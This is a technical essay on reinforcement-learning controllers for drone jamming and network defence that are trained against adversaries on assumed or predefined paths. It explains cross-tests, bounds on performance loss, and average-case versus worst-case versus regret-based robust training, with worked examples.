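# Reinforcement learning against adversaries whose movements are unknown: how assumed attacker paths weaken trained policies

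## Training a controller against an opponent whose path is unknown

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error: the controller tries actions, receives a numerical score for what follows, and shifts toward the actions that score well. Engineers use it for tasks that involve an opponent, such as keeping a radio link private, evading a pursuer or guarding a computer network. Training usually takes place in a simulator, and the people who write the simulator must decide how the opponent moves. They often fix its path before training begins. A real opponent may take a different path, and some researchers in drone communications believe that controllers trained this way do worse outside the simulator.

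*Secure Low-altitude Maritime Communications via Intelligent Jamming* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a ship too far from shore to reach a base station, so a drone relays data to it. Radio signals over open water are easy to intercept, and a hostile drone nearby listens in. A second friendly drone therefore transmits noise at the listener. Some of that noise reaches the ship, so the jamming drone has to find positions where it can jam the listener without jamming the ship, on a limited battery and while the ship and drones all move. The ship follows a known route, but the friendly side does not know the hostile drone's route in advance.

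The two friendly drones, steered by one program, are the *defender* here, and the hostile drone is the *adversary*. (In other studies the jammer is the adversary and the defender tries to keep talking through the noise.)

### Policies, rewards and hidden states

The controller works in short time slots. In each slot it receives information about positions and transmit powers, then chooses how far each friendly drone moves and how strongly it transmits. The *policy* is the rule that maps information to action, usually a neural network. An *episode* is one run of the task from start to finish, and a drone's *trajectory* is the sequence of positions it occupies during an episode. After every slot the controller receives a *reward*. In the maritime case, the reward rises with the amount of data kept private and falls with the energy the drones use, with penalties when the ship's reception drops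 below a minimum or too much jamming reaches the ship. Training repeats the task many times on servers and adjusts the network's weights to increase total reward. *Deployment* is the use of the finished policy on real drones.

The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of reinforcement learning in computer security, define it by five components: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The aim is a policy that maximizes the expected value of

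r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward in slot t. Huang and colleagues set γ to 0.9, so a reward ten slots away counts for about 35 percent of an immediate one. The word "Markov" refers to an assumption: the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on anything earlier.

The hostile drone's position is part of the state, and its way of moving is part of the transition function, along with the physics of flight. If the drone starts to move differently, the transition function changes, and the decision process is no longer the one the policy was trained on.

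The controller also rarely sees the whole state. The hostile drone may conceal its position for a while, and its intentions are never visible. A *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP, describes this situation, in which the controller receives an observation that carries only part of the state and has to infer the rest. Designers usually help by giving the policy memory. They feed it the last few observations or use a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from slot to slot. Huang and colleagues give such a network the hostile drone's recent positions and use it to estimate the current one. Memory helps to the extent that past movement carries information about the next move, but many designers do not provide it. Of the 66 security papers that McFadden and colleagues reviewed, 20 treated a partially observable task as fully observable, and another 20 did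 so in a milder form.

### Secrecy rate

The usual score for a private radio link is the *secrecy rate*, which is the legitimate receiver's data rate minus the eavesdropper's, or zero if the difference is negative. Each rate, in bits per second per hertz of bandwidth, is log₂(1 + q), where q is the strength of the wanted signal divided by the combined strength of jamming and background noise.

An example with invented numbers shows how the score depends on position. With the jammer off, let q be 15 at the ship and 7 at the hostile drone. Their rates are log₂16 = 4 and log₂8 = 3, so the secrecy rate is 1. When the jammer flies close to the hostile drone and starts transmitting, q falls to 7 at the ship, for a rate of 3, and to 1 at the hostile drone, for a rate of 1. The secrecy rate doubles to 2. If the hostile drone then moves toward the relay while the jammer stays put, the ship's rate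 remains 3, but q at the hostile drone rises to 15 and its rate to 4. The difference is −1, which counts as zero. The jammer is then using energy and degrading the ship's reception without providing any secrecy.

Not every paper applies the floor at zero. *Efficient Joint Trajectory Optimization and Resource Allocation for Secure UAV Networks* (Alwarafy, Hayajneh and colleagues, 2026) defines the secrecy rate as a plain difference, so a negative value lowers the total. Secrecy rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare directly.

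### Five assumptions about how the adversary moves

Simulators differ widely in how much freedom they give the adversary. The options form a rough ladder.

In the simplest case, the adversary is stationary. *Secure Physical Layer Communications for Low-Altitude Economy Networking* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of secure drone communication, lists several designs against eavesdroppers fixed on the ground and one against an eavesdropper fixed in the air. In these settings the defender can learn good positions and power settings, but it gets no practice in following a moving target.

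An adversary on a **predefined path** follows the same route at the same times in every episode, whatever the defender does. The defender can therefore learn a timetable, such as being north of the ship in slot 40. It may learn to ignore sightings of the adversary, because the slot number already gives the adversary's position. The adversary is never anywhere else in slot 40 during training, so the defender cannot learn what to do if that happens.

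A **scripted** adversary follows a hand-written rule, which may include reactions to the defender. Computer-network simulators often use scripted adversaries, whose "movement" is progress from one machine to the next. McFadden and colleagues use a simulator with two scripted intruders. B-line heads straight for a critical server, while Meander tries to take over the whole network on the way. A defender trained against a script can learn how it reacts, including quirks that no human attacker would share, but never faces an attacker who drops a tactic because it has stopped working.

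Next comes movement by a **random process**. The best-known example is the *random waypoint model*, which Camp, Boleng and Davies (2002), in *A survey of mobility models for ad hoc network research*, set out step by step. The moving object pauses for a set time. It picks a destination at random within the simulated area and a speed at random between a minimum and a maximum, travels there in a straight line, pauses, and starts again. In their illustration the area measures 300 by 600 meters and speeds run from 0 to 10 meters per second. Two relatives are also common. In the *random walk* the object draws a new direction and speed at fixed intervals, with no memory of the old ones, which produces abrupt stops and sharp turns. The *Gauss–Markov model* smooths these out by computing each new speed from the previous one:

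sₙ = αsₙ₋₁ + (1 − α)s̄ + √(1 − α²)·x

Here s̄ is the long-run average speed, x is a random draw, and α, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets how much past speed affects the next speed. At α = 0 the past has no influence, and at α = 1 the speed never changes. Direction follows the same formula.

A defender trained against random movement cannot rely on a fixed schedule of the adversary's movements, so it has to respond to the adversary's current position. It can also learn statistical patterns, such as that random waypoint travelers pass through the middle of the area more often than the edges, because many straight routes cross it. But it cannot learn to handle an adversary that moves with a purpose, because a random waypoint eavesdropper makes no effort to reach a good listening spot or stay there.

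Knowing which mobility model a study uses is also not enough to tell how much its objects move. Camp and colleagues point to a study that combined speeds of at most 1 meter per second with pauses of one to five minutes in five-minute runs, so the objects barely moved. Alwarafy and colleagues use the random waypoint model for a ground eavesdropper, but the eavesdropper changes position once every 1,000 training episodes, so the defender trains against a stationary target between changes.

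An **adaptive** adversary chooses or learns its movements in response to the defender. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) warn in *Agent-Based Anti-Jamming Techniques for UAV Communications in Adversarial Environments* that hostile drones can quickly change location, power, direction and strategy. Some researchers model the contest as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Training against an adaptive adversary can teach the defender tactics that still work after the adversary responds, but the real adversary may not respond as the simulated one did.

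The ladder is only a rough scale of difficulty. A good script may be a tougher opponent than a random process because it can react to the defender.

In all these cases the adversary changes the state of the POMDP by moving, and the argument over predefined paths is about adversaries of this kind. Other attackers corrupt the defender's observations instead. In *spoofing*, an attacker broadcasts false satellite navigation signals that make a drone miscalculate its own position. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey of learned control in mobile networks, covers a related attack in which compromised devices falsify their reports of signal strength. Policies trained to withstand one kind of false reading do not necessarily withstand another. In the spoofing tests of *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025),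 a policy with no special protection outscored several that had been through robustness training.

### The claim about predefined paths

In their review of earlier maritime work, Huang and colleagues write that the studies share the limitation of assuming predefined eavesdropper trajectories. They argue that this assumption ignores the randomness and adaptability of real eavesdroppers, "causing performance degradation when deploying the trained model in real-world scenarios." In their introduction, they say more cautiously that one such study's assumption "may invalidate the method" when the eavesdropper's live position is unknown.

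The paper gives no measurements to support either sentence. Its simulations compare training algorithms with each other, and jamming with no jamming, but they do not test a policy trained on a predefined path against an eavesdropper that follows a different one. The claim is plausible but untested there. It also covers two kinds of eavesdropper, and a policy might cope with one that wanders at random but still fail against one that watches the jammer and flies around it.

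### Why simulators use fixed paths anyway

Training a controller takes a very large number of interactions, and each one on real equipment uses communication capacity, energy and time, as *Digital Twin Enabled Simultaneous Learning and Modeling for UAV-assisted Secure Communications* (2026) notes. Controllers are therefore trained in simulators, where the easiest adversary to implement is a list of coordinates.

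Simple movement is also easy to share. A research page on the *Random Waypoint Model* describes the pattern of connections the model produces between wireless devices as "easy to communicate and reproduce", and a fixed list of positions is even easier. Two teams can therefore compare their algorithms against exactly the same opponent.

According to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017), ordinary single-agent methods are enough when opponents do not learn, since the environment stays Markovian, but opponents that learn break the Markov property. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that the defender's expected score can then change even when its own policy stays fixed, and that the usual convergence guarantees no longer apply. The desire for stable training also affects other parts of simulators. Alwarafy and colleagues, for example,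 use an averaged model of radio signal loss instead of drawing clear or blocked conditions at random in each slot, partly to get "stable DRL convergence" (DRL is deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks).

The last reason designers invent an opponent's movements is that they lack data on real ones. Camp and colleagues prefer recorded movements, which they call traces, but accept invented movement where no traces exist. Traces of hostile drones are hard to get because adversaries do not cooperate and, as Yang and colleagues point out, detection equipment has limits.

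Fixed opponents are common well beyond drone research. McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 security papers and judged that 23 failed to account for changes in the environment over time and 13 accounted for them only in part. The most common gap was the behavior of other actors, as when a paper assumed a fixed attacker. Their sample excludes multi-agent reinforcement learning, where opponents that learn are likely to be found, so the counts are weak evidence about that branch of the field.

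### The cross-test

Testing the claim requires a *cross-test*, which means training a policy against one adversary and then running it, without further training, against another with everything else unchanged. McFadden and colleagues recommend such tests against unseen strategies and carry one out with their two scripted intruders. Scores in their simulator are negative, and zero is the best possible. A defender trained against the B-line intruder scores −19.0 against that one and −104.1 against Meander.

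The drop of 85 points overstates the harm done by training on the wrong opponent, because Meander is also harder to stop. Even a defender trained against Meander scores only −61.0. About 42 of the 85 points therefore reflect the tougher intruder, and about 43 reflect the mismatch between training and test. A cross-test can separate the two effects only if it includes a policy trained on the new adversary.

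Holding everything else constant matters just as much. In the same simulator, McFadden and colleagues kept the intruder and swapped only the order in which the intruder and defender act. One defender's score fell from −17.2 to −72.7. At sea, the wind, radio channel, sensors and eavesdropper's route would all differ from those in simulation, so a poor result would not by itself show that the predefined path was the cause.

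## Theory: why a policy fitted to one path can fail on another

Game theory describes exactly how changing the adversary affects a trained policy, and it bounds how much performance can drop when the old and new adversaries are similar.

### From a game to an ordinary decision process

A *two-player Markov game* is a Markov decision process with a second agent. In every slot, the defender picks an action a and the adversary picks an action b. The game then moves from state s to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a, b), which depends on both actions. The adversary's policy, σ(b | s), is the probability that it picks b in state s.

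If σ stays the same throughout training, the defender can average over the adversary's choices. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, write the averaged transitions and rewards as

Pσ(s′ | s, a) = Σ σ(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

rσ(s, a) = Σ σ(b | s) · r(s, a, b)

where each sum runs over the adversary's possible actions b. Neither left-hand side contains b. The game has turned into an ordinary decision process with one agent, in which the hostile drone's habits have the same standing as the wind. The policy that scores highest in that process is the *best response* to σ, and reinforcement learning approximates it. Nothing in the training asks whether the policy would also do well against a different adversary.

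The reduction works only if the state contains everything the adversary's choice depends on. A predefined path depends on the time, so the state must include the slot number. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) shows that if the adversary bases its moves on the last few moves of both sides, adding those moves to the state is enough, and some best response looks no further back than the adversary does. If the adversary's moves can depend on the entire history, finding a best response is computationally hard, according to *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020), assuming that a certain problem of learning from noisy data is as hard as researchers believe. A fixed list of coordinates avoids these difficulties, which is one more reason for its popularity.

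### The cross-test loss

Let V(π, σ) be the expected discounted reward of the defender's policy π against adversary σ. Suppose π is the best response to the training adversary σ, and π′ is the best response to a new adversary σ′. The *cross-test loss* is

V(π′, σ′) − V(π, σ′)

or the best score attainable against the new adversary minus the score of the old policy against it. It is never negative. Game theorists call a gap of this kind *regret*. Ghosh, Mahdavi and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Deployment of Robust AI Agents for Human-Machine Partnerships*, study the same quantity with an unfamiliar human partner in place of the adversary. They prove that it can be arbitrarily large for an agent that has to stick to one policy. (If the reward per slot never exceeds R, the gap cannot exceed R/(1 − γ), so "arbitrarily" means that one can always construct a worse problem.)

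In the computer-network test by McFadden and colleagues, the mismatch caused a loss of 43 points. The true loss is probably larger, since the defender trained against Meander may not have learned a best response.

A loss can also go unnoticed. If the new adversary has a weakness that the old one lacked, the old policy can keep its score even though a better policy is now available.

### Left or right

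*Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022) illustrates the extreme case with rock-paper-scissors. A player who trains against an opponent that always plays rock learns to play paper, which wins every round until the opponent switches to scissors, and loses every round after that.

A slightly more complex game shows where such losses come from. At each step, an eavesdropper chooses the left or right side of a ship, and a jammer simultaneously chooses a side to cover. The jammer scores 1 if it picks the eavesdropper's side and 0 otherwise, and it sees afterward where the eavesdropper was. During training, the eavesdropper chooses left on odd steps and right on even steps.

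The table compares four rules the jammer might follow. It can cover left on odd steps and right on even ones, cover the side where it last saw the eavesdropper, cover the opposite side, or choose a side by tossing a fair coin. The scores are averages per step against five eavesdroppers, excluding the first step, when the jammer has no earlier sighting to use.

| Jammer's rule | Alternates in phase | Alternates one step late | Stays on the left | Moves at random | Knows the rule |
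|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the clock | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cover where last seen | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cover the opposite side | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The late eavesdropper is on the right on odd steps and on the left on even ones, so the clock rule is always wrong. The opposite-side rule still works because the eavesdropper still switches sides at every step. Against the stationary eavesdropper, the clock rule is right half the time and the opposite-side rule is always wrong.

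The last eavesdropper knows which rule the jammer follows but cannot predict a coin toss. It works out where the jammer will go and picks the other side, so it alternates one step late against the clock rule, switches sides every step against the last-seen rule, and stays on the same side against the opposite-side rule. No rule can average more than 0.5 against this eavesdropper. If the jammer covers the left with probability p, the eavesdropper goes to the side the jammer is less likely to cover, and the jammer succeeds with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller.

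A policy's loss is the best attainable score minus its own score. Against the late eavesdropper, the best attainable score is 1 per step and the clock rule scores 0, so its loss is 1 per step. Against the random eavesdropper, no policy can score above 0.5, which is what the clock rule scores, so its loss is zero even though its score is half what it was in training. An engineer who looked only at scores would conclude that the policy failed against both eavesdroppers, when it failed only against the late one.

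### Memorized timing

The clock rule and the opposite-side rule both score a perfect 1 in training, so the training score gives no reason to prefer either. In a realistic simulator the clock rule may well have the advantage, because sightings of the adversary are noisy and have gaps, while the slot number is always exact. A timetable that the real adversary does not keep is a large inaccuracy in the simulator, and Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) warn in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that reinforcement learning will find and exploit even tiny inaccuracies if they raise the score.

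A small change in the attacker's path can greatly reduce a policy's performance. The late eavesdropper visits the same places in the same order at the same speed, but its one-step delay reduces the clock rule's score from perfect to zero.

Removing the slot number from the policy's inputs is of limited help, because the policy can still track time in other ways. A recurrent network can count slots. Battery level falls steadily during an episode and can serve as a clock, as can the position of a ship that follows a known route.

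### States that training never visits

Suppose the jammer uses both inputs and stores one action for each of the four combinations of step (odd or even) and last sighting (left or right). The training eavesdropper produces only two of these combinations: an odd step after a sighting on the right, and an even step after a sighting on the left. In both, the clock rule and the opposite-side rule choose the same action.

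They differ only in the other two combinations, for which training provides no feedback. The jammer's behavior there depends on incidental factors such as the network's initial weights and how it extrapolates. The late eavesdropper produces only those two combinations, so of two jammers with identical training records, one could score 0 against it and the other 1.

A drone's state has many continuous dimensions, so a single path covers very few of the possible states. Dann and colleagues note that a simulator can match everything one policy experiences and still be wrong about states that policy rarely or never visits. Similarly, a defender trained on one path learns little or nothing about states that path rarely or never reaches. Mistakes also compound, because a poor action in an unfamiliar state tends to lead to another unfamiliar state.

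A trained policy can still do well against an unfamiliar opponent. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested policies trained to play simulated robot games against opponents that moved at random or lay limp, which the policies had never faced in training. Most of the policies did well, but they did much worse against opponents trained specifically to beat them.

### Reactions that training never shows

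When the adversary follows a predefined path, the part of the averaged transitions that describes its movement does not depend on the defender's action, a. An action can increase the reward through the defender's own position, signal or energy use, but not by changing how the adversary moves. The defender therefore learns nothing in training about driving the adversary away, luring it or cutting off its escape.

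In the maritime case, a jammer does well to fly straight at an eavesdropping drone that follows a predefined path. But a real drone might back away from whatever approaches it. A jammer coming from the open sea would then push the drone toward the relay, where its reception is better. A jammer trained against a drone that retreats could learn to approach from the relay's side and push it out to sea.

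A policy trained on one path can also miss a chance to exploit how the attacker reacts. In the left-or-right game, an eavesdropper might always move to the side the jammer left uncovered on the previous step. A jammer that alternates sides would then catch it at every step, because each of the jammer's moves determines where the eavesdropper goes next. The clock rule scores 1 by luck, because it happens to alternate. A jammer that stays on one side scores 0.

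This kind of adversary responds to the defender's *moves*, but its policy is still fixed, so the averaged transitions exist and a defender can learn a best response to them.

### Predictability

An adversary that responds to the defender's *policy* is harder to deal with because the transitions then depend on that policy, so there is no single decision process to solve. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives self-driving cars as an example: once they are on the road, pedestrians and other drivers may change their behavior, and the environment may no longer be the one the designers expected. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, call this problem "self-undermining". Other agents have more reason to change a regular pattern in their behavior the more a policy exploits it.

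Training against a predefined path leaves the defender especially exposed here. Every decision process of the kind described above has at least one best policy that is deterministic, so it always takes the same action in the same state. A randomized policy can match it but never beat it, and in the left-or-right game randomizing scores only half as much during training. Unpredictability helps only against an attacker who tries to predict the defender, and an attacker on a predefined path does not.

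The reduction also works in reverse when the defender's policy no longer changes. Gleave and colleagues fold the frozen policy into the transitions, which leaves the attacker an ordinary decision process to solve. They point out that freezing a policy after validation is standard practice in safety-critical systems, because further learning could introduce new faults. Their attacker doesn't need access to the network's weights, but it does have to play against the policy many times and observe what it does. An eavesdropper that passes only once can't study the policy this way.

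The measured loss against an opponent like this depends on whether the opponent may respond to alternative rules. Against the clock rule, the informed eavesdropper alternates one step late. If those moves are held fixed, the opposite-side rule would have scored 1, which gives the clock rule a loss of 1. But the eavesdropper would have noticed the switch and stayed put. If it may respond to each candidate rule, the best attainable score is 0.5, and the clock rule's loss is 0.5. The second calculation illustrates *policy regret*, which *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) uses for adversaries whose behavior depends on all the policies the learner has adopted so far.

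### A bound on the loss

All the examples so far involve large changes in the adversary. If the change is small, we can prove that the loss is small too.

The guarantee uses the *total variation distance* to measure how much two adversaries differ in a given state. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two adversaries give to any group of actions. It is 0 if their action probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. For example, if one drone turns left with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.5, and both otherwise turn right, the distance is 0.1. Suppose that the distance between σ and σ′ is at most e in every state, and that the reward lies between 0 and R and depends only on the state and the defender's action.

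The first step is to bound how much the transitions differ. If the two adversaries are run side by side, arranged so that they choose the same action as often as possible, their actions differ with probability at most e. Whenever the actions agree, the next state has the same distribution in both runs, so the averaged transitions also differ by at most e. *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) proves a version of this step.

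Next, take any one policy of the defender and let D be the largest difference between its values against the two adversaries, over all starting states. The immediate reward is the same in both cases. A difference in future value can arise in two ways. The next state may differ, which happens with probability at most e and costs at most R/(1 − γ), the largest possible total reward. Or the next state may be the same and the values from there on may differ, by at most D. Both lie one slot ahead, so the factor γ applies:

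D ≤ γeR/(1 − γ) + γD

Solving for D gives

D ≤ γeR/(1 − γ)²

This result is a form of the *simulation lemma*. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects the number of slots in which the adversaries can diverge, and the other reflects how long the effects of a divergence last.

The cross-test loss compares two policies, so it needs one more step. Split it into three parts:

[V(π′, σ′) − V(π′, σ)] + [V(π′, σ) − V(π, σ)] + [V(π, σ) − V(π, σ′)]

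The first and third parts each measure how one policy's performance changes when the adversary changes, so neither exceeds D. The middle part is zero or negative because π is the best response to σ. The loss is therefore at most 2D. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows this for any policy trained on an inaccurate model. If training falls short of the best response, the shortfall adds to the bound.

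With γ = 0.9, the value Huang and colleagues used, and R = 1, the largest possible total is 10. An adversary that differs by e = 0.01 can cause a loss of at most 1.8. Once e passes about 0.056, the formula is no longer informative because its bound exceeds 10. At e = 0.1, for example, the bound is 18.

Part of the trouble is that the derivation overcounts. It charges for a new divergence in every slot, even after the two runs have already parted. Lobel and Parr correct this by tracking how much the two runs still overlap, and obtain the tightest possible bound on D. Under the assumptions here it comes to

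D ≤ R/(1 − γ) − R/(1 − γ(1 − e))

Doubling it gives a loss of at most 1.65 at e = 0.01 and about 9.5 at e = 0.1. The second figure is too large to be a useful guarantee, and beyond e = 0.11 this bound is uninformative too.

### What the bound leaves out

If two predefined paths require different moves in the same state, their total variation distance there is 1, the maximum, even if the paths run close together. The guarantee therefore gives almost no reassurance about swapping one fixed path for another. Bui and colleagues derive a similar bound from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but it gives even less reassurance. That divergence is infinite when one adversary makes a move to which the other gives zero probability, as happens wherever two fixed paths require different moves. These bounds suit an adversary that mostly keeps to its path and occasionally strays.

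The loss from occasional straying depends on whether the defender can recover. If the left-or-right eavesdropper keeps its timetable but picks the wrong side on 1 percent of steps, the clock rule loses 0.1 out of 10. It is still the best response, so its cross-test loss is zero. The formula would allow a loss of 2, using a bound on D of eR/(1 − γ)², which is slightly higher because rewards in this game depend directly on the adversary's move. The opposite-side rule loses about twice as much as the clock rule, since each stray move also makes it choose wrongly on the next step. So a policy that responds to the adversary's moves is not automatically safer than one that relies on a timetable.

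Now suppose that one stray move lets the eavesdropper steal an encryption key, after which nothing is private. The loss from the same 1 percent is then about 0.83 out of 10, which is the worst case in Lobel and Parr's bound.

The bound also treats all states alike. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023), which covers choosing training environments without a set task, gives a more selective version that averages the difference in transitions over the states the policy visits. An adversary that behaves strangely only in places the defender never goes leaves the defender's score unchanged. The defender can still do worse than the new best response π′, which may go to those places to exploit the strange behavior.

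Sometimes the loss is far smaller than any of these formulas suggest. In *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity*, Shi, Shishika and Wang (2026) describe decision processes that differ only in one number, κ, which sets how the other agent behaves. In their test game, a guard has to stop whichever of two attackers carries a key, and κ sets how heavily the guard relies on its guess about which one that is. They assume that the best policy changes smoothly with κ. Performance is nearly flat around the best policy, so a policy that is slightly off loses very little, and doubling a small change in κ roughly quadruples the loss. The left-or-right game lacks this smoothness because the best response to a predictable eavesdropper jumps from one side to the other.

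### When a fixed path does little harm

Training on a predefined path is fairly safe when the adversary is visible to the defender, cannot move far between decisions, and does not react to the defender's actions.

*Learning Vision-based Pursuit-Evasion Robot Policies* (Bajcsy, Loquercio and colleagues, 2023) simulates a four-legged robot that chases an evader and makes five decisions per second. The evader moves forward at no more than 2.5 meters per second and turns by at most 23 degrees between decisions. Two evaders that start from the same spot, facing the same way, can therefore be at most half a meter apart by the next decision, whatever their plans. The pursuer catches the evader by coming within about 0.9 meters of it. If the pursuer sees the evader clearly at every step, it can correct a wrong assumption about the route before the error grows.

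Total variation distance doesn't measure how far apart two positions are, so positions half a meter apart count as no more alike than positions a kilometer apart. Dann and colleagues recommend other measures for continuous spaces, such as the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the outcomes are.

Observing the adversary helps only if the policy has learned to use those observations. A pursuer that receives the evader's position relative to its own body can reuse what it learned on one stretch of path on another. If the policy receives map coordinates instead, it has to learn each part of the map separately, and a single path may cover very little of the map.

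Policies that only react to an attacker's current position also suffer less when the assumed path is wrong, because they benefit less from knowing the path. Bajcsy and colleagues tested pursuers against an evader that followed a regular weaving path. A pursuer that responded only to the evader's current position trailed behind it, while one trained to predict where the evader would go cut it off and caught it in about a quarter of the time.

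An adversary with little effect on the outcome also poses little risk. The bound in Ghosh and colleagues includes a factor for the other agent's *influence*, which is how much its actions can change the probabilities of the next state. If the influence is zero and the rewards stay the same, training with the wrong agent does not reduce the policy's performance. An eavesdropper too far away to pick up a usable signal from anywhere on its possible routes is close to that case.

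A speed limit on the adversary offers much less protection once the adversary reacts to the defender. The defender can easily correct for an evader that moves half a meter per decision in a direction unrelated to the defender. But these small moves can add up to an escape if the evader uses each one to get behind an obstacle or out of the camera's view.

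## Theory: what average, worst-case and regret training each guarantee

A designer who doesn't know how the adversary will move can train a policy against many possible adversaries instead of one. The designer must then choose which adversaries to include (the *allowed set*) and how to combine the policy's scores against them.

Even when the allowed set is fixed, different ways of combining the scores can favor different policies. The invented example below gives the scores of three policies against three adversaries. A policy's regret against an adversary is the best score in that adversary's column minus the policy's own score.

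| Policy | Adversary 1 | Adversary 2 | Adversary 3 | Average | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 7 | 4 | 6.3 | 4 | 2 |

Policy A has the best average, B has the best worst case, and C has the smallest worst-case regret. The table does not include random mixtures of these policies. A defender that picks a policy at random before each episode, choosing A with probability 1/4 and C with probability 3/4, has an expected regret of only 1.5 against every adversary.

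### Average score

Randomized training maximizes

Σ p(σ) · V(π, σ)

where V(π, σ) is again the expected score of policy π against adversary σ, and p(σ) is the probability the designer assigns to σ. The procedure barely differs from ordinary reinforcement learning. At the start of each episode the simulator draws an adversary from p, perhaps with a new route or a new speed, and the algorithm updates the policy after a batch of such episodes. Roboticists call this *domain randomization*. The defender doesn't know which adversary it has drawn, so the task is a POMDP, and a policy with memory can learn to work out the answer during the episode.

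If training fully succeeds, no policy has a higher average score under p than the trained one. The guarantee for any single adversary is much weaker. Because regret is never negative, a policy with average regret r can have regret as large as r/p(σ) against an adversary σ. With r = 0.01, regret could reach 10 points against an adversary that appears in one episode in a thousand. Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019) write in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that training on randomized environments "only guards against common situations".

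Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how common a situation must be in training for an agent to learn to handle it. A simulated mouse was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which lay in the top-left corner of most training mazes. Always going to the corner works almost every time in training but fails when the cheese is elsewhere. The researchers varied the share of training mazes with the cheese elsewhere, then tested the mouse on such mazes. Randomized training taught it to find the cheese only when that share reached about 10 percent. In a similar game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1 percent was enough. These mazes contain no opponent, so the percentages don't carry over to eavesdroppers, but a rare evasive maneuver could go unlearned in the same way.

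The choice of policy also depends on p. In the table, A has the best average if the three adversaries are equally likely. If adversaries 1 and 2 are equally likely but adversary 3 has a probability above one half, C overtakes A, and above about 0.71 B overtakes both. Designers who lack data on real hostile drones have little basis for choosing p.

Averaging doesn't make the defender unpredictable either, because a fixed distribution over fixed adversaries still amounts to a single decision process. If every sequence of sides is equally likely in the left-or-right game, every rule the jammer could follow scores 0.5 on average, so training doesn't reward the coin toss over a predictable rule.

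### Worst-case score

*Maximin* training maximizes the lowest score in the allowed set:

min V(π, σ)

where the minimum runs over the adversaries σ in the set. The guarantee is a floor. If the lowest score is v, the defender can expect at least v against any adversary in the set, and nobody has to estimate how likely each adversary is. When the left-or-right eavesdropper may follow any sequence of sides, the coin toss has a floor of 0.5 and every deterministic rule has a floor of 0. Maximin therefore rewards unpredictability where averaging doesn't.

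The allowed set is usually too large to search one adversary at a time, so researchers train a second network to find adversaries against which the policy scores low. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early deep-learning form of this idea. Its adversary pushes on the body of a simulated robot while the robot tries to walk or balance. The pushes stand in for errors in the simulator, such as the wrong friction. The adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's, which makes this a *zero-sum game*. The robot learns for a while against a frozen adversary, then the adversary learns against a frozen robot, and the cycle repeats. Pinto and colleagues chose a learning adversary because the robot could overfit to a fixed one. They also had to limit the adversary's force, because too much would stop the robot from doing its task at all,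 although with no force the method reduces to ordinary training.

The researchers compared their method with ordinary training on five simulated bodies. When nothing pushed the robots during testing, their best policy scored higher than the best ordinary policy on two bodies (5,854 against 5,418 for a two-legged walker, for example), the same on one and slightly lower on two. When the researchers changed the robots' mass or friction after training, the adversarially trained policies generally held up better. Training for robustness reduced performance little here, but the tests involved physical disturbances, and an opponent that moves with a purpose may be harder to prepare for.

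Maximin's floor applies only if training finds the maximin policy, and alternating training can cycle without finding it. In a single step of the left-or-right game, if the jammer always covers the left, the eavesdropper learns to go right. The jammer then learns to cover the right, the eavesdropper switches to the left, and the cycle repeats without reaching the coin toss. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) notes that earlier researchers found instability even in simple linear systems.

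The floor also applies only to the expected score, so a policy that scores well on average against the worst adversary can still occasionally fail badly in an episode. Pan and colleagues address this by making the defender avoid variance and the adversary seek it.

The other drawback of worst-case training is caution. In the table, B gives up 3 points relative to C against adversary 1 to gain 1 point against adversary 3. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, argue that real attackers are often weaker than the worst case, since they may have to get past protected sensors and the best attack is hard to find. Against these weaker attackers, policies trained for the strongest attack perform worse than necessary. The attackers in the paper falsify observations, but the argument applies equally to movement.

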